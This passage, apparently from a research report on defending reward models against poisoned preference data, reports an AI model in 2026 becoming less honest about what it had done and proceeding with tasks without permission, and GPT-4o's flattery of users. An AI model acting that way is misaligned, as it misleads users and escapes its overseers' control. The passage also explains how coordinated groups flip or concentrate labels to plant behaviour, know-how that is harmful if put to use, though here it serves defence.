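| Flip the 5% with the highest scores | 71.8 | 75.1 |

The method was much better at damaging the reward model than at improving it. Flipping about 510 well-chosen labels lowered the smaller model's score by nine points, while removing about 4,100 suspicious comparisons raised it by two. In this test, the attacker has the reward model and the whole dataset, and can flip any label. Even with 5 per cent of labels flipped, neither model's score for ordinary chat fell, so a developer who tested only chat would have missed the damage.

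Shi and colleagues removed comparisons that were already in the datasets and did not test the method on planted false labels, so it is unclear how well it would catch a coordinated group. It would probably miss a group promoting a brand, because all 32 features are about safety. A group that supplied most of the comparisons on some narrow kind of harm might reverse which features the method counts as safe, since it infers this from the labels it is screening.

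### Training that tolerates false labels

A developer can also leave false labels in the data and correct for them during training. This is simple if the errors are random. Suppose 75 per cent of people prefer answer A, but one label in ten is flipped by accident. A then gets $0.9 \times 75 + 0.1 \times 25 = 70$ per cent of the labels, and a developer who knows the error rate can calculate the original 75 per cent.

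Coordinated groups choose which labels to flip, so some researchers allow for the worst case. According to Kleine Buening and colleagues, Mandal and colleagues assume that an attacker has manipulated a fixed fraction of the samples and can alter both the behaviour that people compare and their feedback on it. Two other teams, led by Bukharin and Cheng, make the same kind of assumption, but their attacker can only flip preferences.

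A small calculation shows what such an assumption can achieve. If a group supplies at most a share $c$ of the labels on a question, and answer A gets a fraction $s$ of all labels, the fraction of honest contributors who prefer A lies between

$$\frac{s-c}{1-c} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{s}{1-c}$$

Suppose a coordinated group casts a share $c$ of the votes comparing answers A and B, and A receives a share $s$ of all votes. A's share of the honest votes then lies between $(s-c)/(1-c)$ and $s/(1-c)$, with the bounds capped at 0 and 1. With $c = 0.05$ and $s = 0.60$, that range is 58 to 63 per cent, so most honest votes favour A however the group voted. With $s = 0.52$, the range is 49.5 to 54.7 per cent, so the developer can't tell which answer honest people prefer, and a cautious training method would not push the model far towards either.

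A limit on the group's share of the whole dataset does not limit its share of the labels on any one question. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 questions with 100 labels each, and the group supplies 5 per cent of the labels, or 5,000. It needs 51 of the 100 labels on a question to outvote unanimous honest contributors, so it can decide the majority answer on 98 questions. In the small-town election example, the group supplied 500 ratings and honest users 100. If all 500 favour answer A, along with 20 of the honest ones, the formula allows honest support for A to be anywhere from 20 to 100 per cent. The developer then can't tell which answer honest people prefer, even if it knows the group's share. Training that tolerates 5 per cent of false labels gives no guarantee on a question like this.

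### What filters cost honest contributors

Honest people with similar opinions can look like a coordinated group. Consider a filter that flags any two people who agree on all 50 items they share. In a group of 10,000 unconnected people who agree with one another on 70 per cent of items, it would flag only about one pair. If the members of a community agree on 90 per cent of items, about one pair in 200 would agree on all 50. A community of 1,000 has about 500,000 pairs, so the filter would flag some 2,600 honest pairs.

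A filter with low error rates can still exclude many honest raters. If it catches 90 per cent of 500 fake accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of 100,000 honest raters, it flags 450 fake accounts and 1,000 honest raters. If those 1,000 all come from a community with 2,000 raters, the filter excludes half of that community's raters.

SAGE had a similar problem. It removed about 200 clean pictures when the researchers took the same number of verified clean pictures from each class, but about 1,500 to 2,200 when they chose the verified pictures at random. A filter can easily misclassify a kind of honest contribution as poison if it has no verified examples of that kind. Shi and colleagues found that safety scores stopped improving when they removed more than 4 per cent of the comparisons, which they think was because they were discarding rare but informative borderline cases.

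Even filtering out careless annotators can change the conclusions drawn from a dataset. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied ratings, from 0 to 100, of how harmful various requests to an AI were. They called an annotator inconsistent on a pair of similar requests if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. The typical annotator was inconsistent on more than a third of the pairs. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to the same request worded differently.

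Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests. The more consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points higher on average than the other half, so the filter tended to keep stricter raters. This link may be partly arithmetic, because someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room for a 15-point difference.

Ghafouri and colleagues found no demographic, political or psychological trait that predicted inconsistency well, so a developer could not avoid the problem by recruiting different kinds of people. They say nobody yet knows whether filtering in this way produces a better reward model. The new verdicts may be closer to what people really think or may mainly reflect the views of people who rate strictly.

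A filter of this kind can also help a coordinated group, because its members follow instructions and so rate consistently. Suppose 10 of 100 raters collude, and the filter removes half of the 90 honest ones. The group's share of the judgments rises from 10 to 18 per cent, which is enough for its answer to win where honest raters are right only 60 per cent of the time.

A developer can limit these harms by giving flagged ratings less weight or having someone review them, instead of deleting them automatically. Reviewing 1,450 flagged accounts takes far less work than reviewing 100,500.

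### Why the trained model needs testing too

A filter can classify every example correctly and still miss a problem, because harm sometimes depends on the whole mix of data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, training on poisoned number lists had no noticeable effect on a model until the researchers added similar clean lists. Finding such an effect requires training a model on the full mix and testing it.

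Tests are good at finding broad changes in a model's behaviour, but only if the developer measures that behaviour. Suppose an old model flatters the user in 10 per cent of its answers and a new one does so in 15 per cent. If the developer counts flattering answers to 1,000 prompts from each model, the gap of five percentage points is more than three times the standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

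Pre-release tests are much worse at finding behaviour tied to an unknown trigger. If the trigger appears in one ordinary prompt in a million, a test with 10,000 ordinary prompts has about a 1 per cent chance of including it. Han and colleagues note that an image classifier's overall accuracy likewise looks normal when the attack affects only one picture or when none of the test pictures contains the trigger.

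A group that manipulates user feedback has to put its target into that feedback, which gives the developer a way to look for it. The developer could sort the rated conversations by subject, take a few prompts from each, and compare a model trained with the ratings to one trained without them. Three prompts on each of 10,000 subjects would make 30,000 prompts, which software can run and compare. Reviewers would then look only at the subjects where the answers changed most. The method requires training a second model, and many of the changes will be improvements that honest users asked for. It could also miss a trigger that is only a phrase, because sorting by subject would not pick it out.

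### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update to GPT-4o shows that user feedback can cause a harmful change that several kinds of test miss, even when nobody is attacking the system. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, its first account of the problem, the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous".

The second account, from 2 May, is more complicated. The update combined several changes, including a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of the model's memory of past chats, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. User ratings probably added to the problem because people sometimes favour answers that agree with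 them. OpenAI did not say how much of the change came from the ratings.

Before OpenAI released the update, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged flattery. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. Despite the testers' doubts, it released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

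The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied partly on thumbs ratings. If users reward flattery, training on their ratings produces a flattering model, and similar ratings then make that model look better in the test. Adding participants would have made the estimate of users' approval more precise without revealing the problem. Filtering out dishonest ratings would not have helped either, since users can sincerely like being flattered.

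The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions late that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so many people had already used the flattering version.

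OpenAI promised several changes:

- It would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a release, even on the basis of testers' impressions and even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for flattery to its release process, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch.
- It would give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.
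- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

The promise to take testers' impressions more seriously is probably the most useful against manipulation, because an expert tester may notice something that no existing test measures. But an expert is unlikely to ask about the one small town or rare drug that a group has targeted.

### Reviews, staged release and rollback in 2026

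In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the model was lazy less often than before, but had become less honest about what it had done and more likely to go ahead with a task without asking permission. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI had promised this kind of decision after the GPT-4o update, although deception and acting without permission are more serious than flattery and easier to define.

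People outside the teams that build the models can also slow a release. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, that the committee had twice formally requested that models be delayed.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, simulations of deployment, and audits in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out different protections for research, internal use and public release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI also says it wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

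Releasing a model in stages can reveal problems that tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests.

Releasing a model to a small share of users first works better for catching broad problems than narrow ones. One per cent of 500 million users is five million people, who would soon notice if the model flattered everybody. But if 10,000 people will ask about a town's election, a release to 1 per cent of users reaches only about 100 of them. If 2 per cent of those 100 rate the answer, the developer gets two ratings, and the users may not know that the answer was wrong.

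Some review processes also concentrate on much larger dangers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers catastrophic risks as defined in a US law and systemic risks under the EU's AI Act. These categories are unlikely to include a chatbot recommending the wrong headphones because of a few hundred coordinated ratings.

Rollback has limits too. It worked quickly for GPT-4o because the fault was obvious and the previous version did not have it. A group's ratings might influence a model for months before anyone notices, and by then several earlier versions may have been trained on them. Going back to an older model could also undo unrelated improvements. The developer would still have to find and remove the group's ratings before training the next version, or the planted behaviour could return.
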